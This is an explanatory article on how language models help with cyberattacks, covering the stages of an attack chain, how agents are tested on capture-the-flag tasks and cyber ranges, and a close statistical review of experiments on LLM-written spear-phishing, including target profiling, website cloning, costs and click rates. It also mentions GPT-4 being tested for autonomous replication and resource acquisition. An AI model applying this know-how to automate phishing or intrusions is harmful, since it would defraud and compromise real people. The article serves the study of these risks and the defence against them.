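# Language models in cyberattacks, from phishing emails to multi-step network intrusions

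## The stages of a cyberattack and the kinds of help a model can give

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or steal from a computer system without its owner's permission. Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables them to answer questions and write prose and computer code. Attackers need much the same skills to write persuasive messages, read unfamiliar code and work out what to try next on a machine they have never seen. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, governments, AI developers and security researchers have tried to find out how much of that work a model can take over.

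In 2023 the usual view was that language models were useful for phishing (sending deceptive messages meant to make the recipient click a link, open a file or give up information) but weak at the longer operations that come after it. Judging either claim requires some idea of what those operations consist of and how much the human attacker still does.

### An attack on a small company

Suppose an attacker wants to lock the files of a furniture maker with thirty employees and demand money for their release. Security specialists describe such a case as an attack chain, the sequence of stages from the first research on a target to the attacker's final goal. A standard version, the ATT&CK matrix from the American non-profit MITRE, has fourteen stages, but five steps are enough to follow this example.

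The attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information that could help them break in. The company's website names its bookkeeper, a trade magazine mentions its timber supplier, and a job advertisement lists the software the office runs. So far the attacker has not touched the company's network.

The next stage is first entry, which MITRE lists as initial access. One way to get in is social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing or disclosing something useful to the attacker. A message to the bookkeeper in the timber supplier's name would be spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one recipient with information about that person. The other way is through a vulnerability, a flaw in a program or in how someone has set it up. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. In this example, the bookkeeper enters her password on a fake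 page, which gives the attacker access to her account.

Her account can open invoices and email, but it cannot install programs on other people's computers or delete the backups. The attacker therefore needs privilege escalation, which the security company Palo Alto Networks describes as gaining higher-level permissions. The next step is lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside the network. To reach the server that holds the designs and the customer records, the attacker has to find out which machines exist and which passwords open them. MITRE counts these as separate stages, discovery and credential access.

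In the last stage, the attacker achieves the goal, which in this case is to copy the customer records out of the network (exfiltration) and then encrypt the files so that the company cannot use them. MITRE calls this kind of damage "impact". Throughout the attack, the attacker must also keep a foothold, control the captured machines remotely and avoid detection.

These stages make different demands. A phishing message is a single text that the attacker can write without knowing anything about the inside of the network, and if it fails, the attacker can write another. Privilege escalation and lateral movement take a series of decisions, each of which depends on what the previous step revealed, and a clumsy step may alert somebody. A model's success at writing phishing messages is therefore poor evidence of how well it would handle these later stages.

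The value of help also depends on where the attacker is stuck. If our attacker already has a dozen employees' passwords but cannot get beyond their accounts, better phishing emails won't help. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, bases its method on this point. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real instances in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's threat intelligence group and from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates breaches. They used these to assemble representative attack chains and look for bottlenecks, the stages at which automation would matter most. Because the 12,000 instances are attempts, they are better evidence of where attackers try to use AI than of where it works for them.

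### Three kinds of help

The attacker targeting the furniture maker could ask a model to write a text or a piece of code, such as a message in the supplier's style, which the attacker then reads and sends. The attacker could also use the model as an adviser. After getting stuck in the bookkeeper's account, for example, the attacker could describe the situation, ask what to try and carry out the suggestion by hand. Or the attacker could give the model a target and a goal and leave it to run the operation, issuing the commands and reading the results itself.

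These kinds of help differ mainly in who catches the mistakes. David C and Paul J discussed the first two in *ChatGPT and large language models*, a blog post of March 2023. Both were technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises the country on cyber security. They thought the models of the day suited simple tasks better than complex ones and were mainly useful for saving experts time, since an expert can check the output. For complex malware (malicious software), they judged that an expert would do better to write it from scratch than to correct a model's attempt. They considered the risk of a less skilled attacker producing highly capable malware to be low.

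Their example of advice was helping an attacker who is already inside a network but cannot raise their privileges or find the data they want. A model's answer would resemble a search result with more context. It might help the attacker complete a step beyond their own skill, or it might be only partly right and lead them to do something that gets them caught sooner. A novice would have trouble telling good advice from bad, which limits how far advice can replace expertise while it remains unreliable.

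When a model carries out the operation alone, nobody checks each step. The model has to detect that a command has failed, work out why and choose another, perhaps many times in a row. This is much harder than writing one good email. Researchers can test a generated message by sending it to volunteers and counting the clicks. They can test a model's advice by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the usual tools, and the difference in how well the two groups do is called uplift. To test autonomous operation, they need an environment in which the model can act.

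### Agents and the settings in which researchers test them

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, describes an early example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, put pre-release versions of GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC was testing whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources, and one of the tasks was a phishing attack on a particular person. ARC found the model ineffective at autonomous replication, but the experiments were preliminary and used neither task-specific training nor the final version of the model.

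A model's results depend a good deal on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that has tested models since 2023, compared two of its own scaffolds on a set of cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the better scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) as the unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. A low score may therefore be due as much to the scaffold as to the model.

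It may also reflect a small token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post, models could use up to 2.5 million tokens on short, self-contained tasks and up to 100 million when attacking a simulated network. AISI kept the 2.5 million limit so that it could compare newer models with older ones, and acknowledged that this understates what the newer ones can do.

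Two kinds of test recur throughout the research. The first is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that a model or person solves by recovering a hidden string of text, the flag. It might require finding a weakness in one website, or working out what a program does without access to its source code. Scoring is simple because the solver either recovers the flag or doesn't. The drawback is that each puzzle isolates one skill. In the furniture maker's case, it would correspond to a single step of the attack, with the earlier steps already done.

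A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack can run safely and researchers can score its progress. It comes closer to testing a full network intrusion. One of AISI's ranges contains nine flags that together form a multi-step attack, so researchers can see how far a model got even if it stops halfway. Ranges still differ from real networks. Those in AISI's May 2026 post were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to the network, so they did not test whether a model could help gain that access, for example by writing a phishing message to a bookkeeper.

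The difficulty of a target also depends on the flaws in its software and on whether its owner installs updates. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when someone finds or exploits it. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers can use it only against systems whose owners have not installed the update. Finding a zero-day usually takes original research, while exploiting a known flaw in an outdated system may take only a published description. If our furniture maker had not updated its office software for two years, the attacker would not need a zero-day.

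A hardened target is a system whose owner has configured and patched it according to good security practice. An active defender is a person or automated system that watches for an attack and responds while it is under way. A company can have one without the other. An attacker has unlimited time on a well-configured network that nobody monitors, and a model tested on a range without a defender has the same advantage.

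### Where the early summary came from

The blog post by David C and Paul J contains the first half of the 2023 summary, which covers phishing. They expected phishing emails to become more convincing in the near term, because models imitate writing styles well and work in many languages. This would especially help attackers who had strong technical skills but could not write fluently in their victims' language.

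The GPT-4 system card gives a fuller early account. OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity experts to try the model on two groups of tasks. Their conclusion about social engineering was more reserved than later summaries suggest. They found that GPT-4 was not a ready-made upgrade to existing practice, because it did poorly at factual work such as listing targets and at using recent information to make a message more effective. When a person researched a target and supplied suitable background, though, the model drafted realistic material, and one tester used it to write targeted emails to a company's employees.

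The findings on technical work were mostly negative. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but it performed poorly at building exploits for them. OpenAI judged that it offered no improvement on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or navigating a network, and that it was worse than those tools at discovering new vulnerabilities. OpenAI blamed the small context window and the model's tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI did see some use for the model in chores such as reading logs and summarising data collected in an attack.

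These findings were the opinions of expert testers. OpenAI published no success rates for the cyber work and said its expert testing in general was not a comprehensive evaluation. The findings are a reasonable account of what skilled people could get from GPT-4 in early 2023, but a weak basis for predicting what later models can do, especially since one of the two limits OpenAI named, the context window, could be enlarged.

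In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. It drew on classified intelligence as well as academic and industry sources, and it assessed AI's impact by stage of attack and type of attacker. On its scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, criminals and hacktivists |
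|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

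The table's contrast between phishing and lateral movement matches the 2023 summary, but its other rows fit less well. The NCSC also expected gains at the end of an attack, because a model that summarises documents quickly helps a thief identify what is worth stealing. It expected gains in reconnaissance too, although OpenAI had found none when comparing one model with existing tools. The NCSC's forecast was broader, covering AI in general over the next two years. The NCSC thought AI would make existing techniques for malware, exploits and lateral movement more efficient, but that this work would still rely on human expertise, so any limited gains would go to attackers who were already capable. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and outsiders could not check the individual ratings because the NCSC did not publish the intelligence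 behind them.

Its successor, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared in May 2025. The NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI for social engineering, but it now expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before the end of the forecast period. Skilled people would have to stay involved, though they would experiment with automating parts of the chain. In the NCSC's vocabulary, "unlikely" covers a range of probabilities well above zero, and a forecast about "advanced" attacks did not rule out automated attacks on poorly protected networks. The NCSC also warned that technical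 surprise was likely.

Results from 2026 have made the second half of the summary out of date. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published that April, reports that the Anthropic model completed a 32-step simulated attack on an undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The NCSC's outlook has also changed. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report by the London defence think tank RUSI on a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, gives the NCSC's assessment that in 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities at scale in the ageing technology of critical national infrastructure.

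## How a model researches a target and drafts a phishing email

In OpenAI's early tests, GPT-4 could draft a targeted email but needed a person to research the target. Several teams have since built software that does both. Much as a human attacker would, it collects public information about the target, condenses it into a short profile, and drafts a message from that profile.

Most of the detail in this section comes from two experiments. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) emailed 101 volunteers recruited around universities. They mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university that regularly sends its staff simulated phishing emails. They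 used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, reasoning that an attacker who wants secrecy would avoid online services.

### Collecting public information

The first step is to search the web for the target's name or email address and collect a handful of pages. Czybik and colleagues searched for each staff member's address and kept the first five results. They found public information for 4,010 of 7,741 employees, or 52%. The rest could receive only generic phishing, because the software had no information to tailor a message with. Universities tend to publish a lot about their staff, so the share may well be lower at a private company.

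Heiding and colleagues used an agent that read what it found and decided whether to keep searching. It usually stopped after two to five sources. The volunteers had stated their university and field of work when they signed up, which made it easy for the agent to pick out the right person even when the name was common. An attacker may lack this information, and one who has only an address must first work out whose it is. Maroni (2026) made this the first step of a similar system in a master's thesis in Milan.

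Social media is another source of information about a target. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) took up to 20 posts from each of 200 public Instagram accounts and measured how much new information each additional post added. Most of the information came from the first few posts, and by the tenth, each post added very little. They concluded that 10 to 15 posts are enough to build a message on, so a fairly short record can suffice if it contains the right kind of information.

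### Condensing it into a profile

The web pages a search returns are full of menus, legal notices and information about other people, so the model has to pick out the statements about the target and summarize the person's job, interests and affiliations. The typical error is to include facts about someone else with the same name. Czybik and colleagues found that their models occasionally combined details about people with similar names or wrote profiles too general to be useful, but they don't report an error rate.

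Heiding and colleagues scored each profile on a three-point scale, and 88% received the top score, defined as "correct and sufficient information". Another 8% described the right person but contained little or nothing useful, and 4% described the wrong person. The team sent 51 emails based on such profiles, so the 4% amounts to about two people. The researchers did the scoring themselves, and "sufficient" reflects their own view of how much information an email needs. The volunteers had also supplied their affiliation and field, so the 88% is probably too high for cases where the attacker knows only the target's email address.

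A longer profile doesn't necessarily make a better email. In the German experiment, the people with the most public information were the least likely to click. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more freely and lost the specific details. Their text measurements support this only slightly. A median of 17% of the words in long profiles reappeared in the email, compared with 18% for shorter profiles. People with a large public presence may also be more wary of unexpected mail.

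### Drafting the message

For the last step, the model receives the profile and a fictitious sender, and it returns a subject line and a message. The writing itself is rarely the problem. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their automated emails needed no changes and a further 25% only small changes of wording. On the same scale, 25% of the emails from their 2023 work had needed no changes. (In their discussion they set that 25% beside the 88% for profiles, but the two figures measure different things.)

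The content is less reliable. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had five models write 17,916 emails to the owners of the 200 Instagram accounts. The posts of an average account named eight or nine people, places, organisations and the like. The emails contained between 17 and 50 such names, most of them invented, and typically used only one or two details from the target's posts. Some inventions don't make an email less convincing, since a recipient can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar organisation exists. Others would immediately reveal the email as fake, such as a reference to a timber order that the bookkeeper knows her company never placed.

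The researchers had told the models to write nothing if they lacked enough material. The models applied this instruction very differently. From the same accounts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produced 1,423 emails, while Google's smaller Gemma 7B produced 5,045. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may invent less. A model can also refuse to write the email, but safeguards have difficulty detecting phishing requests because a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

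### Copying a website

The link in a phishing email often leads to an imitation of a site the target knows, like the fake page where the bookkeeper entered her password. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) tested whether coding agents could build such an imitation for somebody who cannot program. They gave each agent a picture of one real website and five differently worded requests to copy it. They report testing 40 models and collecting 200 sets of code, but their results table lists only 37 models.

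An attempt succeeded if the code ran without errors and displayed a page. Of the 37 models, nine succeeded on all five attempts, 12 on some of them and 16 on none. The researchers compared a screenshot of each working site with the original, pixel by pixel. Four OpenAI models scored between 54% and 100% for similarity, and no other model scored above 31%.

Malloy and Bissyande scaled those percentages from 0% for the least similar copy to 100% for the closest, so a score of 100% does not mean that a visitor would mistake the copy for the original. No human viewers took part, and a convincing page can lose points in a pixel comparison merely because its elements sit slightly lower on the screen.

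The failures are hard to interpret too. Many of the broken sites needed only small repairs, but the researchers didn't make them because their imagined user couldn't have. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also came built into the coding software, while the researchers connected the others through an outside service, so this difference in setup may explain some of the gap. The researchers write in their description of the method that no model refused, but in their results they name two that did, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3.

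### What an email costs

Czybik and colleagues report that generating 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or $0.03 each. They spent $20 on web searches and about $100 on renting a graphics processor for 50.5 hours. Their introduction instead gives a budget of $150 for emailing the 3,310 people in the automated group, or about $0.045 each. The cost section itemises only the $120, so it is unclear what the larger sum covers. The $120 excludes the work of writing the software and the time the researchers spent reading every email before sending it.

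Other cost estimates are similar. Heiding and colleagues paid OpenAI and Anthropic about $0.04 per email for research and drafting together. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues report less than one cent, but that covers only the model's processing of a single email.

In the German experiment, a senior researcher doing the same work by hand spent seven minutes on each email, with strict limits of five minutes for research and two for writing. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on four targets while trying to gather as much information as their software did, and needed about 34 minutes per target. At the average US wage they use, $34.55 an hour, a tailored email costs between $4 and $20 in labour.

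If the bookkeeper is the only target, automation saves the attacker at most $20. That is little compared with the large ransom that access to her account could lead to, so the attacker would do better to spend another hour improving the message. Czybik and colleagues' handwritten emails drew more clicks than their automated ones.

An attacker who emails thousands of people earns little from the average recipient. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful attack, which brings in $136. They took the 2.35% from ordinary online marketing because they had no better figure. At the click rate in their experiment, average revenue is about $1.70 per email sent. An attacker who spends $4 or $20 of labour on each email loses money, while one who spends $0.04 makes a profit. The difference is smaller where labour is cheap. At the global average wage in their model, $2.25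 an hour, 34 minutes of work costs about $1.28, which is less than the revenue per email.

Automation also has a fixed cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their software took 260 hours to develop, which cost $16,120 at an engineer's wage. The table adds this to the running cost and compares the total with the cost of manual work at the US wage.

| Number of targets | By hand, 7 minutes each | By hand, 34 minutes each | Automated, including development |
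|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $20 | $16,120 |
| 100 | $400 | $2,000 | $16,100 |
| 3,310 | $13,300 | $64,800 | $16,300 |
| 10,000 | $40,300 | $195,800 | $16,500 |

On these figures, the software saves as much time as it took to build after roughly 830 emails if the alternative is 34 minutes of work per email, and after about 4,000 if the alternative is seven minutes. An attacker who gets the software from someone else could reach that point much sooner. Coding agents have improved since the team built the software, so building it may now take less than 260 hours.

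### Why a persuasive email may not get a click

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues considered it unethical to send their emails to the account holders, so they instead had three language models judge each email on eight yes-or-no criteria, including whether it was persuasive, whether it was personalised and whether the sender was credible. No model judged its own writing. Two people checked 150 of the emails, and the models' majority answer matched theirs in about 98% of judgements.

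The researchers applied the same procedure to 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from a collection run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The judges considered 9% of the real emails personalised and 33% persuasive. Of the generated emails, they considered 75% to 92% personalised and 78% to nearly 100% persuasive, depending on the model that wrote them.

The researchers also recruited 70 people online. Each person read three phishing emails, either generated or real, along with two genuine business emails, and rated how suspicious they were on a scale from 1 to 5. The generated phishing averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. People who read the generated phishing found the genuine business emails more suspicious, rating them 3.11 on average.

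These ratings are good evidence that the generated emails read well, but much weaker evidence that targets would click, partly because the raters were not the targets. An email about a jazz festival looks personal to a stranger, who cannot tell that the festival doesn't exist or that the recipient gave up jazz years ago. This is a serious gap because the emails contain so many invented details. The model judges could compare an email with the target's posts, but they knew nothing else about the target's life.

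The comparison with real phishing is also biased. The real emails came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognised them as fraudulent, and more convincing attacks that nobody reported would be missing.

High agreement between the models and the human checkers shows that both applied the criteria in the same way, but neither group could tell whether emails that meet the criteria get more clicks. Someone paid to assess a screenshot reads all of it carefully, whereas an employee with many unread messages may delete the email after reading the subject line, or believe all of it and still have no interest in the link. A spam filter may also block the email before it reaches the employee.

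## Experiments on whether people click

The click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a message, means little on its own because it depends on who the recipients are, what they have heard about phishing and what the email offers them. The more useful experiments randomly divide similar people into groups, send each group a different kind of email and compare the results.

In these experiments, personalised emails written by language models drew more clicks than ordinary mass phishing. It is less certain whether they do as well as emails written by a skilled person, and the two main experiments gave conflicting results.

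### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) emailed 112 volunteers who had signed up for what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. The first group received existing phishing emails, and the second received emails written by GPT-4. The third received emails the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, co-author Arun Vishwanath's guidelines for making a message credible and relevant to its reader. The fourth received emails written using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

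Emails written by GPT-4 alone had a click rate of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails people wrote using the V-Triad. Each group had about 28 people, so one person changes the rate by more than three points, but the two ranges are still 25 points apart at their closest. In 2023, a person with a good method probably did better than GPT-4 alone, which fits the cautious assessment OpenAI's outside testers gave that year.

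IBM got a closer result when it compared an email written by ChatGPT with one by its own social engineering specialists. IBM's *KI gegen menschliche Täuschung* says the team usually takes about 16 hours to write such an email, while ChatGPT took five minutes and five prompts. The human-written email drew slightly more clicks. Three companies had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after reading the emails because they expected too many of their employees to click. The test therefore covered only one healthcare company, with one email from each side, so the result may depend on the two texts as much as on who wrote them.

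Later experiments were much larger. Bethany and colleagues (2025) tested lateral phishing (phishing sent from an account inside the organisation) on 9,129 people at a university. According to a review by Czybik and colleagues, the model's emails did about as well as human-written ones. Weinz and colleagues (2025) tested 36,699 people in three organisations. Click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, mainly at smaller companies, and model-written emails sometimes did better than conventional phishing.

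Chance matters less with so many recipients. But both teams used fixed templates, so a difference in click rates could come from a template's topic. Neither team tested personalisation, which is where a model saves an attacker the most time.

### An experiment with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues tested personalisation in their 2026 paper. They recruited volunteers through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. As in 2023, the sign-up form mentioned targeted marketing emails but not phishing or click tracking. They then randomly divided the volunteers into four groups.

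The researchers took a spam message about a research workshop from their own inboxes, toned down its wording until email programs stopped blocking it, and sent it to the control group. They expected fewer than 5% of people to click.

For the human expert group, the researchers wrote an email themselves, using the V-Triad and well-known principles of persuasion. It offered a place on a multidisciplinary research project, so the same text could go to everyone in the group with only the name changed. The researchers call this semi-personalised because it relies on a few facts about the group, such as that its members study or do research.

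The other two groups received emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from a profile of each recipient. One group received them without any human changes. For the other group, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending the emails. They changed the text of 48% of these emails, usually by only one or a few words.

In the control group, 3 of 26 people clicked (12%), compared with 13 of 24 (54%) for the human expert email, 14 of 26 (54%) for the fully automated emails and 14 of 25 (56%) for the automated emails with human help. (One passage of the paper swaps the sizes of the two automated groups, but only the sizes given here produce the published percentages.) Both automated groups had 14 clicks, so human help appears to add two points only because that group had one person fewer.

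The researchers also asked the volunteers why they had or hadn't trusted the email. About 40% of the answers in the automated groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% for the human expert email and none in the control group. This supports the idea that the tailoring itself had an effect. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, since the researchers had to use their own domain. An attacker who had taken over the timber supplier's mailbox wouldn't have this problem when writing to our bookkeeper.

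The human expert group also had a mistake in 11 of its 24 emails, where the link extended over the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 people clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as planned (38%). Heiding and colleagues instead compare the 11 with the whole group, 72% against 54%, but the whole group includes the same 11 people. With so few people, the gap between 73% and 38% could be chance, but it shows how uncertain the human expert group's 54% click rate is.

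### How little 54% of 25 people establishes

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed on par with those written by human experts. That claim is easier to judge if we know how far a click rate in such a small group could be from the rate in a very large group of similar people. The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

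For a click rate p in a group of n people, the simplest formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a click rate of 0.54 among 25 people, the standard error is about 0.10. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of roughly 20 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 74%. The Wilson method, which works better for small groups and which Heiding and colleagues use for the error bars in their chart, gives 35% to 72%.

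The claim of parity is about the difference between two such groups, and the uncertainty in each group adds to the uncertainty in that difference. Click rates for the automated emails and the human expert email differed by less than half a percentage point, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 28 points in favour of the human email to 27 points in favour of the model's. The data are therefore compatible with true rates of 65% for the human email and 40% for the model's, or the reverse.

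By the same calculation, the automated emails were 42 points ahead of the control group's spam message, with an interval of about 20 to 65 points. This result is much firmer, and it is good evidence that these emails beat that spam message among these volunteers. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a large effect, but to measure the difference between a model and a human expert to within 10 points either way, they would have needed about 190 people in each group.

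Heiding and colleagues also compare their results with those of 2023 and see rapid improvement in the models. The click rate for model-written emails rose from 30–44% to 54%, but the rate for human-written emails fell from 69–79% to 54%, and people are very unlikely to have become that much worse at phishing. The two experiments used different volunteers and different emails, and either difference could have moved the rates. The newer prompts also included the V-Triad's advice, which the researchers had kept out of GPT-4's own group in 2023.

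### An experiment with 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues had a far larger group because they built their experiment into the compulsory phishing training for staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig. A week before the first emails, all staff received training material, notice of the exercise, and instructions to delete anything suspicious. The emails arrived over two weeks. The university's spam filter was set to let them all through, so the experiment measured only people's reactions.

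The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 4,010 employees with public information. A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote each of them an individual email, using the same web sources and invented senders as the models. Another 600 received a generic email, and the remaining 3,310 received a personalised email written by the models. Everyone without public information received a generic email.

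The researchers tested two generic phishing emails. One was a password-reset message from the university's earlier training, which they adapted to the university's file-sharing service. The other was a survey invitation, which they chose from three drafts by GPT-4o. The click rate was 3.7% for GPT-4o's email and 4.1% for the human-written one, so for generic phishing it made little difference whether a person or the model wrote the text.

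People clicked on personalised emails more often than on generic ones. The published click rates are 3.9% for generic phishing overall, 10.0% for the models' personalised emails and 24.2% for the handwritten ones. The 10.0% is slightly too low for this comparison because it is 330 clicks divided by all 3,310 emails sent, while the other two rates are based only on emails that arrived. Counting only delivered emails, the models' rate is 10.4%.

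Of the 99 people who received a phishing email written by a person, 24 clicked. The confidence interval for that rate, 17% to 34%, is well above the models' rate, so the difference is too large to be chance. However, one person wrote all of these emails and may be unusually good or bad at writing phishing emails.

### Why the same experiment gives 2.74, 2.4 and 1.8

Czybik and colleagues report in their January 2026 preprint that personalisation raises the click rate by a factor of 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary published by their institute, BIFOLD, for the conference that August, gives 2.4 in the text and "three times as effective" above it.

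Based on the preprint's counts, the 2.74 is the click rate for all personalised emails (354 clicks from 3,276 people) divided by the rate for all generic ones (144 clicks from 3,653). The personalised emails include the handwritten ones. Without those, the click rate for the models' emails was about 2.6 times the rate for generic phishing.

BIFOLD doesn't explain how it got 2.4, but two other comparisons in the same data give that ratio. The handwritten personalised emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as the models', and the models' personalised emails drew 2.4 times as many as the handwritten generic one. The abstract by Czybik and colleagues in the conference programme still has "almost triples", which fits 2.74 but not 2.4. The figure to use for personalised against generic phishing is therefore 2.74.

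However, neither number comes from comparing similar people. The half of the employees without public information clicked on generic emails at a rate of 3.6%, compared with 5.9% for those with public information. One possible reason is that more addresses in the group without public information were out of use, since a larger share of emails to that group failed to arrive.

The fairest comparison includes only people about whom public information was available, whom the researchers had divided at random. Among them, 10.4% of those sent the models' personalised emails clicked, compared with 5.9% of those sent generic ones, a ratio of about 1.8. Only 32 people in the generic group clicked, so the 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from about 1.25 to 2.5.

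Even this factor does not isolate the effect of personalisation. The models' emails were mostly about conferences, seminars and possible collaborations, while the generic emails were about a password and a survey. Staff had seen similar password messages in earlier training, so some may have recognised the pattern.

People with the longest profiles clicked least on personalised phishing, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% of those with the shortest profiles. Both groups clicked on generic emails at the same rate, 5.5%, although each group's rate is based on only ten clicks. If people with long profiles were simply more careful, they should have clicked less on the generic emails too. This suggests that the models wrote worse emails when they had more material.

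### Adding personal details step by step

Both experiments compare at most two degrees of personalisation. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) instead added information in four steps. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each participant supplied their name, employer, job title and duties, along with a coworker's first name and a project the two shared.

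GPT-4o used these details to write eight emails for each participant. Two mentioned only the workplace. The next two also used the participant's name and job title, two more added the duties, and the last two added the coworker and the project. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing and that none of the links worked, so the results measure stated intentions. When emails mentioned only the participant's workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. The figure was 36.4% when emails also included their name and job title, 36.3% when they added job duties, and 43.0% when they added a coworker and project. Only the last figure differed clearly from the workplace-only result.

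The participants' explanations show why more detail doesn't always help. In 329 comments about personal details, participants cited them 220 times as a reason to believe the email and 109 times as a reason to doubt it. One participant's email mentioned lesson plans, which that person never writes. GPT-4o made such mistakes even though the participants had described their own jobs. An attacker would have to find the same facts online, and could easily get more of them wrong.

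Among participants who chose not to open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails included more tailored details, and the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behaved the same way at work, a company's security staff would receive fewer warnings about the most carefully tailored emails.

These percentages are a poor guide to real click rates. About a third of participants' answers favoured opening an email personalised only with their workplace, while generic emails sent to the German staff had a click rate of about 4%. The groups differ in many ways, but people who have been told an email is harmless and must choose one of four answers have less reason to be careful.

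Press coverage has blurred this distinction. *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, an article from the Utah news outlet KSL, reports that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click. This figure appears to be the study's odds ratio of 2.29. Odds are the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of all other answers, and they grow faster than percentages. Nobody in the study clicked on anything, and the share of answers in favour of opening the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, a factor of 1.35.

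The table shows the results, with intervals calculated by the Wilson method. In the survey, the same people judged several emails, so a simple interval would be misleading.

| Experiment | Type of email | Clicks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 112 volunteers | GPT-4 | – | 30–44% | – |
| | Human, with the V-Triad | – | 69–79% | – |
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 volunteers | Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
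| | Human expert, one text for the group | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| | Model, personalised | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| | Model, personalised, with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 staff | Generic, all recipients | 144 of 3,653 | 3.9% | 3.4–4.6% |
| | Generic, people with public information | 32 of 547 | 5.9% | 4.2–8.1% |
| | Model, personalised | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
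| | Human, personalised | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |
| Francia and colleagues, 180 workers, stated intention only | Model, workplace only | – | 31.9% | – |
| | Model, with coworker and project | – | 43.0% | – |

### Why the two main experiments disagree about human experts

Heiding and colleagues found no difference between a model and a human expert, but in the Braunschweig experiment the human writer did more than twice as well as the model. The most obvious difference between the experiments is who received the emails. Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive emails related to their interests, and many were students or researchers who might welcome an invitation to a project. The Braunschweig employees had regular training and had just received a warning about phishing.

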